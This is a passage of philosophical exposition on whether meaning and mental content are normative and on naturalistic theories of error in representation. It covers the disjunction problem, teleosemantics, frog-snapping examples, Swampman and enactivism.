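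Another problem is that people often have good reason to speak falsely. If Ana tells a burglar that the green door is red, she has done nothing she ought not to have done, all things considered. Normativists say that she had a semantic obligation but that a stronger one overrode it. Anandi Hattiangadi replies that a real obligation doesn't lapse merely because nobody cares about it, and this one seems to. Suppose Ana and a friend pass the time by calling everything the wrong colour. They don't seem to be violating any obligation. Daniel Whiting maintains that they are, though not a serious one. His position is consistent, but it doesn't give anyone who didn't already believe in the obligation a reason to do so.

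Alan Millar and others appeal to a different sort of mistake. Someone who thinks "arcane" means *ancient* might call an old church arcane. Her belief about the church is true, but she has chosen the wrong word. Millar holds that anyone who uses a word with its ordinary meaning takes part in a practice and so commits herself to its rules, though she may be free to leave the practice. A critic can say that if the speaker in the example always uses "arcane" for old things, then it means *ancient* when she says it, and her only reason to change is her wish to be understood.

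This idea is hard to extend to thought, whoever is right about words. Ana can choose the wrong word for what she means, but she doesn't choose concepts to express her thoughts in. If she reasons about the church just as people reason about ancient things, she is thinking that it is ancient, and there seems to be nothing for her to misuse. Tyler Burge argued that people can think with concepts they only partly understand, such as *arthritis*, because usage in their community helps determine which concept they have. But his argument assumes that the thinker defers to her community. Someone who deferred to nobody would still have concepts, so even if Burge is right, it doesn't follow that concepts as such bring obligations.

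### Ought Ana to believe every truth?

Normativists about thought usually start from belief. The simplest norm they propose is that one ought to believe *p* if and only if *p* is true. Nobody could comply with this norm, because there are infinitely many truths and some are too complicated for anyone to grasp. If people ought to do only what they can do, the norm is false.

Boghossian's later version drops half of the original norm, so that one ought to believe *p* *only if* *p* is true. This doesn't require anyone to believe anything, but Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007) object in *Does thought imply ought?* that it doesn't forbid anything either. Suppose "You ought to tip the waiter only if the service was good." If the service was bad, you don't have to tip, but you may. Similarly, if the shop is closed, it follows that Ana has no obligation to believe that it is open, but it doesn't follow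 that she ought not to believe it. McHugh and Whiting find that the original norm also fails to forbid false beliefs.

Whiting proposes to replace "ought" with "may". The three versions have these consequences for Ana's belief that the shop is open:

| Norm | If the shop is open | If the shop is closed |
|---|---|---|
| She ought to believe it if and only if it is true | She ought to believe it | She has no obligation to believe it |
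| She ought to believe it only if it is true | Nothing follows | She has no obligation to believe it |
| She may believe it if and only if it is true | She may believe it | She ought not to believe it |

One could also repair the second version by letting the "ought" govern the whole conditional. Ana then ought to see to it that she believes the shop is open only if it is open. This does rule out believing the shop is open while it is closed. But she could also comply by persuading the owner to open it, which is not how a norm for belief is meant to work.

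Whiting's version is better, since it forbids false beliefs and demands nothing impossible. It has an odd consequence for truths like "The shop is open and nobody believes that it is." Ana may believe this while it is true, but her believing it makes it false, and then she may not believe it. In a later paper, Bykvist and Hattiangadi object that a permission is too weak to explain the other norms that philosophers hoped to derive from the norm of truth. When Ana sees customers coming out of the shop with fresh bread, many philosophers would say that she *ought* to believe it is open, which is difficult to derive from the fact that she *may* believe whatever is true. McHugh and Whiting fairly point out that few people conclude there are no principles of ethics just because philosophers haven't agreed on how to formulate them.

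### Is the norm part of what a belief is?

Even if some version of the norm holds, it might apply to beliefs without being part of their nature. McHugh and Whiting illustrate this with the view that whatever is pleasurable ought to be promoted. If that view is true, it is presumably true necessarily, but it doesn't follow that pleasure itself is normative. They quote Rosen's suggestion that facts about belief could consist entirely of non-normative facts, with an independent body of norms applying to beliefs once they exist. Our desire for true beliefs also has a more practical explanation, which is that false ones tend to cause trouble, such as Ana's wasted walk.

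Nishi Shah argues that the norm is more closely tied to belief than this. When Ana asks whether to believe that the shop is open, she ends up asking whether it *is* open. She cannot settle the matter by considering how pleasant the belief would be. Yet her desires can influence her beliefs when she isn't deliberating, as in wishful thinking. Shah's explanation is that Ana has to use the concept of belief when she deliberates about what to believe, and this concept includes the norm that beliefs ought to be true. Wishful thinking doesn't involve the concept, so the norm needn't guide it.

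This would explain why Ana thinks she *shouldn't* believe something for comfort, but not why she *can't*, which is what needed explaining. People often knowingly break norms they accept. Someone may accept that she ought to assert only what is true and still tell a friend that his bad haircut suits him. To explain why nobody can deliberately break the norm of belief in the same way, Shah needs that norm to constrain us in a way other norms don't, which his critics find implausible.

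Even if belief is essentially normative, it doesn't follow that content is. Ana can hope, fear or imagine that the shop is open, and these states have the same content as her belief without being subject to a norm of truth. Boghossian argues that content is normative anyway, because nobody could grasp the notion of content without grasping that of belief, and the concept of belief comes before those of other attitudes, such as desire. But there is evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire the concept of desire first. And as Jeff Speaks has suggested, if beliefs are subject to a norm because they are beliefs, that would explain why their contents seem normative even though they aren't.

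### A norm that arrives too late

Glüer and Wikforss argue that a norm of truth could not guide anybody. If Ana wants to follow the norm "Believe that the shop is open only if it is open," she first has to find out whether it is open, which means forming a view about it. But that is the belief she wanted guidance about, so she has already made up her mind before she can apply the norm. She will also conclude that she is complying, whether she thinks the shop is open or closed. By contrast, "Wear a coat only if it is cold" can guide her, because she can find out whether it is cold before she decides what to wear.

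Boghossian and Wedgwood reply that the norm of truth guides us indirectly. Ana can follow the norm "Believe what your evidence supports" as a way of believing what is true. This is closer to how people think, but it doesn't help the view that thoughts *get* their content from the rules that thinkers follow. To follow the norm about evidence intentionally, Ana needs some grasp of what it requires and of what her evidence is. Those are further states with content. If each of them has its content because Ana is following a rule, she needs yet more states with content to follow that rule, and so on without end. The regress isn't a problem for the more modest view that norms apply to thoughts which already have their content from some other source.

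One can stop the regress by saying that Ana doesn't need to consult the norm. Perhaps she internalised it as a child, and this now causes her to form beliefs in accordance with it, as an experienced driver keeps to the correct side of the road without thinking. But it is hard to say how internalising a norm differs from acquiring a habit. Quine had this worry about the unspoken rules of language, which he thought might turn out to be "an idle label". If all we know is that Ana's upbringing causes her to believe what she has evidence for, we can describe this without mentioning a norm.

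### A map of Eugene

Both the guidance objection and the objection that nobody can believe every truth assume that the relevant norms are for people to follow. Jarvis (2012), in *Norms of Intentionality*, rejects this assumption. On his view, the norms that give a state its content are like the norm that a map of Eugene, Oregon, ought to match Eugene. The map cannot try to match Eugene, and it makes no sense to object that a badly drawn map can't do what it ought to do. Norms of this kind are part of a thing's purpose, so they don't have to guide it.

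Jarvis supports this with an example. Joe draws a map of Eugene from memory and gets some of the streets wrong. José, a city planner, draws a plan for Eugene in which some of the streets are to change. By coincidence, the two drawings are identical, molecule for molecule. Where they differ from the city, Joe's map is mistaken but José's plan is not. Both drawings depend causally on what Eugene is like, so a simple causal connection cannot explain why one is a map and the other a plan. Jarvis says they differ in purpose, because the map is supposed to match the city, while the city is supposed to match the plan. He thinks beliefs and desires differ in the same way, and that Ana believes the shop is open partly because she is in a state that ought to obtain only if the shop is open.

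This avoids the guidance objection completely, but the "ought" now applies to Ana's belief and not to Ana. Her false belief is defective *as a belief*, in the way that a blunt knife is defective as a knife, and nothing follows about what she should have done. McHugh and Whiting mention that there are also good nuclear bombs, in the sense that they do well what bombs are for, and that this doesn't seem to give us reasons to acquire any. Kripke wanted meaning to have consequences for what a speaker ought to say, and Jarvis's norms have no such consequences.

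An opponent can also ask whether purposes involve an "ought" at all. The drawings differ because Joe meant his to record the city and José meant his to change it. These look like ordinary facts about their intentions. Jarvis holds that having a purpose just is being subject to certain norms, but one could equally say that a purpose gives us a way to sort outcomes into successes and failures. Maps also get their purposes from people who already have intentions, but most beliefs have no designer, so their purposes must come from something else. The usual candidate is biological function.

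### Norms between one attitude and another

If Ana wants milk and believes that she must go out to get it, it would be rational for her to intend to go out. Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, thinks that the essential norms of thought are of this kind. He calls them horizontal because they connect one attitude with another. Vertical norms, such as the norm of truth, connect an attitude with the world. Horizontal norms avoid most of the difficulties raised so far. Ana can see what they require by considering her own attitudes, without finding out whether the shop is open, and they don't require her to believe infinitely many truths. Zangwill adds that a thinker can be subject to such a norm without complying with it or even being disposed to comply, so extensive irrationality is no objection.

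He considers two ways these norms could be essential. On the strong view, having an attitude consists in being subject to certain rational norms. On the weak view, which he prefers, the attitude has its own nature, which explains why the norms apply. Ana is subject to the norm because she wants milk, and it would be strange to say that her wanting milk consists in being subject to the norm.

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen had attacked views of this kind in 2008, and he renewed the attack after Zangwill replied. His arguments rest on a principle that is plausible for most value judgements. If someone calls a car good, we can always ask what makes it good, and she should be able to mention something that isn't itself an evaluation, such as its efficient engine. Steglich-Petersen, in *Against essential mental normativity again*, draws two conclusions from this principle:

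1. When a neighbour says that Ana believes the shop is open, we may ask for evidence, and he may mention that she is walking there. But her walk doesn't *make* it true that she has the belief, and he need not be able to tell us what does. So ascribing a belief is not a normative judgement.
2. When the neighbour calls Ana irrational, he can support this simply by saying that she believes the shop is open and also believes that it is closed. If the support for a normative judgement must in the end be non-normative, then ascriptions of belief are non-normative.

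Zangwill can accept both conclusions, because on the weak view an ascription of belief has normative consequences but isn't itself a normative judgement. Steglich-Petersen asks how we know about these consequences. If anyone who understands the word "belief" can work them out by reflection alone, we can deduce an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers since Hume have mostly thought impossible. Zangwill accepts Hume's law for morality but not for rationality. On his view, if a man is angry with someone he doesn't think has done anything wrong, we can deduce that the man is irrational.

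Steglich-Petersen grants that the deduction may be valid but draws a different conclusion from it. If we find a bird that looks like a raven but isn't black, we should check that it is a raven before giving up the generalisation that ravens are black. Likewise, if we can deduce "He is irrational" from facts about a man's attitudes, perhaps "irrational" is not a normative word after all. Several philosophers have independently doubted whether we have any reason to be rational as such. On this view, to call the man irrational is to say that his attitudes fail to fit together in a certain way, which is how Schroeder read Davidson.

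Steglich-Petersen claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, and that seems right. But the outcome of this dispute hardly affects whether we can say what thoughts are in neutral terms. Zangwill says explicitly that, on the weak view, the nature of an attitude is non-normative, although generating norms is essential to that nature. A neutral account could then describe what it is for Ana to want milk. Zangwill would add that something about what Ana ought to do follows from the description, but this would not show that the description was wrong.

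### Concepts and rational dispositions

In *The Nature of Normativity* (2007), Wedgwood defends the more ambitious view that we cannot say what it is to have a concept without mentioning rationality. In McPherson's reconstruction in *Unnatural Normativity?*, the argument begins with two modest claims, that nobody has a concept without some disposition to use it rationally, and that someone could have a concept without any disposition to use it irrationally. Wedgwood also thinks of having a concept as an ability, and it would be odd if an ability consisted even partly of tendencies to go wrong. He concludes that only a thinker's rational dispositions determine which concepts she has.

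Someone might accept this and then try to list the dispositions in neutral terms. To have the concept *if*, for example, Ana might need to be disposed to infer "The shop is open" from "If the lights are on, the shop is open" and "The lights are on". Wedgwood replies that this disposition isn't always rational. If Ana finds the door locked, she should give up one of her premises and not draw the conclusion. The rational disposition is to draw the conclusion unless something defeats the inference, and to say that something defeats an inference is to say that one ought not to make it. We could try to list all the possible defeaters in neutral terms and give Ana a separate disposition to respond to each one. But she might then have the whole set by chance, and Wedgwood doubts that this would be rational thinking.

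He concedes, however, that it may be possible in principle to specify each rational disposition without normative words, though the specification would be extremely complex. McPherson finds it hard to see what this leaves of the original thesis. McHugh and Whiting point out that the normativist could still say that rationality is normative but reduces to something non-normative. That position is consistent, but someone who wants a neutral description of thought could also accept it, since it implies that there is one.

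McPherson also has a counterexample to the claim that having a concept requires the rational disposition. Athena uses "or" normally until a misguided logician convinces her that she may infer "*p* or *q*" only when she accepts both *p* and *q*. With practice, she loses her old habit of inferring it from *p* alone. She still reasons *from* such statements in the normal way, and she can defend her new practice at length with bad arguments. Athena seems to have a false theory about *or* and to reason badly with it now. But on Wedgwood's account, she no longer has the concept, because she has lost the disposition essential to it.

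Wedgwood allows that someone may have a concept by deferring to experts, or by having dispositions that approximate the rational ones. Neither option helps much with Athena. She doesn't defer to anybody about "or", and her new inferences approximate the rational use of "and", although she doesn't mean *and*. McPherson suggests that she keeps the concept because of her history and the way her odd inferences fit into the rest of her thinking. If so, some irrational dispositions can belong to the pattern that makes a concept the one it is. A defender of Wedgwood could deny that Athena still means *or*, but would need a reason independent of Wedgwood's theory.

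### Ginsborg's primitive "ought"

Hannah Ginsborg responds to Kripke's problem with an "ought" that is supposed to be more basic than any rule. A parrot that squawks "green" at green things doesn't mean anything by it, even if it never makes a mistake. A small child who says "green" at the same things may well mean something, although she couldn't state a rule for using the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ginsborg's explanation is roughly that the child is disposed both to use the word in a certain way and to regard those uses as *appropriate*. The first disposition determines what the word means, and the second makes it mean anything at all. The child can have this attitude before she has any idea of meanings or rules, so "appropriate" here doesn't mean "true" or "in accordance with the rule". Since the attitude doesn't guide her, the guidance objection doesn't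 apply.

Alexander Miller doubts that the attitude makes sense on its own. If the child doesn't yet take "green" to mean anything, it is unclear in what respect she could find it appropriate to say "green" when she sees a leaf. Olivia Sultanescu argues that Ginsborg cannot explain how a use of a word could be correct independently of the speaker's perspective. On Ginsborg's account, a child who was disposed to call some blue things green, and to regard this as appropriate, would apparently be making no mistake.

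We can say that the child regards her use of "green" as appropriate without saying that it *is* appropriate, just as an anthropologist can report that villagers consider it wrong to whistle indoors without agreeing or disagreeing with them. So even if Ginsborg is right, no "ought" follows from the fact that a word means something if meaning requires only that speakers take some uses to be appropriate.

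Laurier, in *What does intentional normativism require?*, would say that this is too quick. He distinguishes judgements with normative *force*, which cannot be true unless somebody has an obligation, a permission or a reason, from judgements with a normative *subject matter*, which merely involve a normative concept. "If Ana ought to pay, the shopkeeper will be pleased" doesn't put anyone under an obligation, but understanding it requires the concept of an "ought". Laurier thinks that nearly everyone in this debate has asked whether ascriptions of thoughts have normative force. On his view, even if they don't, normativism would be true if we could not explain what a thought is without using a normative concept.

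This matters for a neutral description because an account of belief that had to use the word "ought" would not be neutral, even if it told nobody what to do. However, Laurier establishes only that normativism could be true in this way. On Ginsborg's theory, whether it is true would depend on whether we can explain regarding a use as appropriate without the concept of appropriateness. A psychologist might try by describing how the child repeats some uses with confidence, hesitates over others, and protests when an adult calls the leaf red. Ginsborg could answer that a well-trained parrot might do all of this too. The psychologist would then have to find another difference between the parrot and the child, and it is not obvious that only a normative word could describe it.

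## Can a state be mistaken without a norm that it breaks?

Even if no "ought" follows from having a thought, thoughts can still be false, and a neutral account has to explain how. The simplest causal account can't do this.

At dusk Ana sees a fox and thinks it is a dog. Let D be the brain state she is in whenever she takes something for a dog. If a state means whatever causes it, D means *dog or fox at dusk*, because dogs and foxes at dusk both cause it. Ana's thought was then true, since she saw a fox at dusk. The same applies to every other apparent mistake, because anything that causes D becomes part of what D means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement whose parts are joined by "or".

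The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the difficulty to Dennis Stampe's work of 1977 and its best-known form to Fodor in 1984. Foxes are one unwanted cause of D, but LSD, a brain tumour or the question of what kind of animal is called Fido might also produce it. When Ana does see a dog, it affects her brain through an image on her retina, yet she isn't thinking about her retina. A theory has to exclude all these causes while still counting dogs as what D is about.

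Stampe suggested counting only what happens in normal conditions. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean twelve years if the weather was normal, and D might similarly mean whatever causes it in good light at a reasonable distance. This excludes LSD and the fox at dusk. However, the retinal image also helps to cause D in good light. We would also need to explain why D means *dog* and not *dog in good light*, and why it still means *dog* after dark. And if we choose the conditions to ensure that only dogs cause D, we must already know what D means.

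### Information and learning

Dretske started from information. Under his 1981 definition, a state carries the information that a dog is present only if a dog is present and the state, given particular background conditions, makes this certain. Information therefore cannot be false, so false thoughts need a different explanation.

His first explanation was that D acquires its meaning while Ana is learning what dogs are. Adults correct her until only dogs produce D, and if a fox produces it later, that is a mistake. Fodor objected that a fox passing at dusk during the lessons would also have produced D. So even then D carried only the information that a dog or a fox was there.

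Dretske later distinguished the information that a state carries from the information it has the *function* of carrying. A fuel gauge with a stuck needle still has the function of indicating how much fuel is left. The gauge gets its function from its designer, but a brain state would have to get one from natural selection or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why this only partly solves the problem. If D has been useful because it indicated dogs, it indicated them by indicating a certain pattern of light. We could just as well say that its function is to indicate the pattern, and then D is not mistaken when a fox produces the same pattern.

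In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature with definite thoughts about dogs must be able to learn any number of new ways to detect them. Ana can learn to recognise dogs by their barking, by paw prints, or by a lead in somebody's hall. Because the signs keep changing, D cannot have the function of indicating any fixed list of them, but it continues to indicate dogs. Philosophers dispute whether this answer works, and it has the awkward consequence that an animal's innate perceptions could never be definitely wrong. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, though he kept it for contents that explain behaviour.

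### Which causes depend on which?

Fodor's own solution, from 1987, appeals neither to functions nor to Ana's past. D means *dog*, on his view, if dogs cause D and everything else that causes D does so only because dogs do. For the fox, this requires two things:

1. If dogs did not cause D, foxes at dusk would not cause it either.
2. If foxes at dusk did not cause D, dogs still would.

Foxes seem to make Ana think "dog" only because dogs do, since she takes foxes for dogs only when they look like dogs to her. The reverse doesn't seem to hold, since with better glasses she could stop mistaking foxes for dogs and still recognise dogs. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence. If it holds, we can say that Ana was mistaken about a fox without mentioning anything she ought to have done.

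But dogs might have failed to cause D in several ways. Ana might have used D for horses, in which case foxes would not have caused it either. Or breeders might have made all dogs look like sheep. Then dogs would not have caused D, but foxes at dusk still would have, so the first condition fails. Fodor needs to exclude the case where dogs look like sheep, and the obvious reason is that Ana would still *mean* the same thing by D. But a theory of meaning can't use that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to separate the right causes from the wrong ones regularly risk relying on meaning in this way. Fodor could insist that the dependence is a basic fact about natural laws, but then it is hard to see how we could check it independently. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* raises a separate difficulty with his assumptions about which properties are causes.

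### A frog that is usually wrong, or never

Philosophers usually test these theories on a frog, which darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Suppose that 100 such specks pass the frog in a day, and that 20 are flies and the rest are seeds and bits of leaf. Suppose also that a fly provides 10 units of energy and a snap uses 1. If the frog snaps at every speck, it gains 20 × 10 − 100 × 1 = 100 units, although 80 of its snaps catch no food.

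A more selective frog might snap only at the ten clearest specks and catch eight flies, gaining 8 × 10 − 10 × 1 = 70 units of energy. Although 80% of its snaps catch food, compared with 20% for the first frog, it ends up with less energy. With these values, snapping at a speck gains energy on average whenever the chance that it is a fly is above one in ten.

Unless we stipulate background conditions that exclude seeds, the signal from the frog's eye to its tongue makes a fly only 20% likely. On Dretske's strict definition, it therefore never carried the information that a fly was present, so it can hardly have the function of carrying that information. It does carry the information that a dark speck is present. Fodor's test gives the same answer. Flies would not set off the signal if specks did not, but other specks would still set it off if all flies turned white. So the signal means *speck*,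 and none of the 80 useless snaps involves a false signal.

Ruth Millikan looks at how the frog *uses* the signal. On her theory, a representation passes between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has fitted to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it acts as the producer by splashing its tail on the water, and the other beavers, the consumers, dive. Diving has kept beavers alive when there was danger, so a splash means danger here and now. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, analyses a monkey's alarm call in the same way, letting the behaviour of the monkeys that hear it determine when the call is true.

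For the frog, the producer is its visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that works its tongue. We can find the content of the signal in two steps:

1. Ask what this consumer did for ancestral frogs that helped them to survive and reproduce. It brought them food.
2. Ask what the signal had to coincide with, on those occasions, for this to work. There had to be food where the frog snapped.

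So the signal means that there is food at that place, and it is false 80 times out of 100. For the signal to have this meaning, food only has to have been there often enough for frogs to benefit from the match between signal and food.

Critics say that this method makes the content too detailed. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy one if a crow had been standing nearby, so the method seems to imply that the signal means *uninfected food with no crow about*. Millikan replies that the frog's eye has no access to signs of infection or crows, so its function cannot be to produce a signal that matches such a complicated condition. But suppose that 19 of the 20 flies are healthy. A speck then makes healthy food 19% likely and food of any kind 20% likely. Millikan would have to explain why the 20% connection is good enough to give the signal its content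 and the 19% connection is not.

Karen Neander looks at how the frog *produces* the signal. On her view, a sensory state represents whatever natural selection favoured the system for responding to. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving specks. It cannot detect whether they are nutritious, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to their nutritional value. Neander also excludes the light on the retina from what the state represents, because selection favoured the response to that light only as a means of responding to the speck. The frog does not likewise respond to specks as a means of responding to food, because that would need a sensitivity to food which its eyes don't have.

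On this account, all the signals in the example are true. Error is still possible but much rarer. A frog with damage to its thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, and its visual signals in these cases are false.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) also ties content to what an organism gets done, but doesn't need separate producers and consumers. Shea begins with outcomes, such as getting food, that a system produces in response to a range of inputs and in varied circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The system must also generally have come to produce the outcome because producing it in the past led to the outcome being selected or learned, or to the organism's survival. Shea calls these outcomes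 task functions. A state has content when its correlation with something in the world, or a correspondence between relations inside and outside the system, explains how the system achieves such an outcome.

In a rat's brain, for example, certain cells fire when the rat is in certain places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. The rat uses the links between these cells to plan routes. If two cells are still linked after a wall has been built between their places, the rat's map is inaccurate and the rat will take a wrong turning. In the frog's case, Shea's approach probably gives a content similar to Millikan's, because the signal's correlation with food explains how the frog feeds itself. Some critics think Shea's conditions are too easy to meet, and his approach may also face the objection about infected flies.

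| Theory | What the frog's signal represents | False signals among the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes it | Whatever sets it off | 0 |
| Dretske, function to indicate | A dark speck | 0 |
| Fodor | A dark speck | 0 |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | 0 |
| Millikan | Food | 80 |
| Shea | Probably food | Probably 80 |

Nicholas Agar proposes another candidate, *small, dark, moving food*, which combines the two main ones, and Manolo Martínez argues for something like *fly*. The disagreement arises because the signal helped frogs through a chain of effects. The signal responded to specks, which led the frog to catch them, and some of what the frog caught fed it. Selection favoured the whole chain, and the theories pick out different parts of it.

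We also need to know what the states represent to assess Dennett's claim that evolution would not preserve a system that produced mostly false beliefs. On Millikan's account, the frog's signal in the example is false four times out of five, and evolution has preserved it because missing a fly does ten times as much harm as a wasted snap. If Neander is right, the same signals are all true, and the frog is no counterexample. Dennett could fairly object that a frog's signal is not a belief, but he would then need to explain why evolution would not also preserve mostly false beliefs when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

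### Rationality as a way to choose between contents

A case invented by Paul Pietroski makes it harder to avoid choosing between the two approaches. In a colour-blind species called the kimu, a mutation gives some animals a brain state, B, that red things cause. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climbers escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

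On Millikan's theory, B means that a place is free of snorf, and on Neander's it means that something is red. Pietroski thinks Millikan's answer is wildly implausible, because kimu would run happily to a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, and some kimu may never have seen a snorf.

Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red. Her argument relies on rationality, which Millikan's theory seemed to do without. Price accepts the view, shared by Davidson and Dennett, that we ascribe contents to interpret behaviour as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that wanting to see red may be reason enough to climb a hill. It also suggests that a science of perception may aim instead to explain how animals see. Neander's contents are more useful for that purpose, because visual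 systems generally have to register an object's surface features before anything else about it.

We could use both descriptions for the frog. We need *small, dark and moving* to explain how its eye works, and *food* to explain why frogs have such eyes. Whether the frog erred on 80 occasions would then depend on which description we were asking about. Some philosophers, including Dennett, accept that there is no single right answer for creatures this simple. Karl Bergman argues that the unclarity is mild, more like the vagueness of "bald" than a complete lack of meaning, and that we needn't expect to find it in human beliefs too.

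These theories are harder to extend to people. Neander's theory of perception cannot cover Ana's belief that the shop will open tomorrow, because future events do not cause present thoughts. Papineau has proposed that a desire is for whatever effect its biological purpose is to produce, and that a belief is true under the conditions in which acting on it will satisfy the desires that go with it. If Ana wants milk and walks to the shop, her belief is true if the shop is open, roughly because her walk will then succeed. But her walk will also fail if the shop is open but has run out of milk. To isolate one belief, Papineau has to compare the different sets of beliefs that it appears in. He also has to deal with desires that cannot bring about their own satisfaction, such as wanting sunshine. He could build these out of concepts that get their content from simpler desires and beliefs, but nobody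 has worked this out in enough detail to settle the matter.

Taylor (2003) holds in *Toward a naturalistic theory of rational intentionality* that all these theories give a convincing picture of what he calls "frog-like" intentionality, which he considers genuine even though it can exist without rational powers. He thinks it is a further question how far they can also explain the combination of content and reasoning found in adult humans.

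### What does "supposed to" mean in biology?

Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Shea all use functions to explain error, and we naturally say that a heart is *supposed to* pump blood or that the frog's signal is *supposed to* coincide with food. If "supposed to" expresses a norm, their theories rely on something a neutral description was meant to avoid.

Most of them understand functions in terms of history. For Neander, an organ's function is what organs of its type did that helped ancestors to survive and reproduce, and so caused selection to favour the genes for it. On this definition, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can no longer secrete any. We can translate "The signal is supposed to coincide with food" accordingly:

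Frogs now have signals of this kind because, on some past occasions, such signals coincided with food and frogs that responded to them got fed.

The translation contains no "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories may all agree that no "ought" follows from a function without further premises. A tapeworm's hooks have the function of fastening it to a host's gut, but that gives nobody a reason to want them to work. So these theorists seem to use "supposed to" as shorthand for a history of selection.

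Nothing obliges us to use past success as the standard for today's signals. The comparison is useful because past successes explain why the mechanism exists, but it does not follow that a signal that occurs without food has violated anything.

The translation also shows why we can't replace "supposed to" with "usually". In the example, the signal usually occurs *without* food, so a statistical standard would make the successful snaps abnormal. A neutral account therefore has to identify which occurrences of the signal explain its survival, not just how often it occurs with food. Error is also different from damage, since on Millikan's account the signal is false when a seed floats past even though nothing in the frog is broken.

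Some philosophers define functions without referring to history. On a theory associated with Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, as the heart contributes to circulation. A few supporters add that biology does not need a notion of malfunction. This view is neutral, but an account of error then needs a standard from somewhere else.

### A person with no past

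Davidson raised the best-known objection to explaining content by history, as a difficulty for his own theory. In 1987 he imagined that particles collide in a swamp and, by coincidence, form an exact physical replica of him. Swampman talks as Davidson would have, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from selection, none of his parts has a function, and on the standard versions of these theories he has no beliefs, right or wrong.

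Suppose instead that the replica is of Ana and appears on her street one morning. The replica walks to the shop, finds it closed, and frowns. We are strongly inclined to say that she mistakenly thought it was open. A physical or chemical description of her would fit the original Ana equally well. If only Ana has a false belief, that difference does not affect what either of them does next.

Millikan and Neander accept this result, arguing that our first reactions are a poor guide to what a thing really is. In 1700 people could easily have imagined water that was not H₂O, though no such water is possible. Intentional states may likewise have a hidden nature, which lies in their history. Nature does not otherwise produce anything so intricate without selection, so we automatically see purpose in Swampman's eyes and thought in his brain. The weakness of the comparison is that chemists could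 show what H₂O explains about water, while defenders of the historical view would have to show that history explains something about Ana's thinking that her present organisation does not.

Papineau instead defends his theory by saying that it identifies what intentional states are in the actual world, so a merely possible creature cannot refute it. Sebastián (2017) tries to block this reply by describing how genetic engineering could produce human-like individuals who are not products of natural selection in the required sense. He concludes that we should not take representation to depend on natural selection.

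One could therefore look for functions that do not depend on a long history. Cao points out that psychologists and neuroscientists freely posit representations without mentioning evolution, and proposes a notion of function that concerns the present. Bence Nanay says, roughly, that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini and Corey Maley define functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival, though they allow some role for the past. On Shea's theory, the replica would presumably acquire functions quite soon, since he counts an organism's own learning and past survival as sources of function. On Fodor's theory, she has thoughts at once if the right dependencies hold in her brain.

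These alternatives have their own problems. Critics have attacked Nanay's definition in particular, and it at least has to specify which possible situations count, since nearly anything might help an animal in some situation. But with these alternatives, a defender of neutral description who finds Swampman convincing can stop appealing to history and still keep a condition that states may fail to meet.

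### Directed at flies without saying anything about them

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think it is a mistake to search for the content of the frog's signal. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that basic ways of responding to the world have no content, meaning that nothing in them refers, is true, or is accurate. An animal can perceive an object, keep track of it and act appropriately towards it without any internal structure that stands for it. Evolution has directed the frog at flies, but the frog does not represent a fly as being there.

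This removes the disjunction problem for frogs. When a frog snaps at a seed, it fails to get food, as a key fails to turn in the wrong lock, but no state of the frog is false. Thoughts with content come later, and only in some creatures.

Rolla, in *Reconceiving Rationality*, goes further and separates rationality from content too. On his proposal, an organism acts rationally if it coordinates its abilities to deal proficiently with its surroundings, and reasoning with contentful thoughts is just one way of doing this. The frog that gained 100 units would presumably count as rational. So Davidson could be right that content requires rationality, even if plenty of rationality in Rolla's sense involves no content.

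Hutto and Myin still have to explain Ana's mistake about the fox, which is a false thought and not just a failed movement. They also need a reason for denying content to the frog, since Millikan has stated when the frog's signal is true and when it is false. If this is not enough for truth and falsity, they have to say what is missing. If the answer is a capacity to justify what one says, their view will be closer to Brandom's than their starting point suggests.

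### An organism that estimates its own prospects

The estimator theory of minimal intentionality starts from the fact that an estimate can be wrong. Its conjecture is that organisms contain a process that continually estimates their fitness, meaning their present chances of surviving and reproducing. The estimate controls how quickly the organism changes in random ways, such as by altering its habits, but it doesn't determine what the organism does. The organism changes quickly when the estimate is low and slowly when the estimate is high.

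This can improve an organism's life without any foresight. Suppose a frog switches at random between a good hunting spot and a bad one. It leaves the bad spot, where its estimate is low, at a rate of ten times a month, and the good spot, where its estimate is high, at a rate of once a month. Over time it will spend about 10/11 of its life, or 91%, in the good spot. If its estimate were wrongly high in the bad spot, it would stay there too long. So selection should favour processes whose output matches actual fitness reasonably well.

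The theory has two attractions. It fits the one-way character of aboutness better than a correlation does, because an estimate is about fitness but fitness is not about the estimate. It also treats error as just a difference between two quantities. If the frog's prospects are poor and its estimate is high, the estimate is wrong regardless of what anyone ought to do about it.

There is not yet any independent evidence that organisms contain such a process, although it could have evolved. If they do, we would still have to explain what makes its output an *estimate of fitness* and not just something that controls the rate of change. One answer is that the process improves an organism's prospects only when its output matches fitness. That may well be right, but it resembles Millikan's account of the frog, with fitness in place of food. The theory would also have to explain how a single estimate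 of overall fitness could lead to something as specific as a thought about a dog, and its defence of this step is so far only a sketch.

### Consciousness instead of causes

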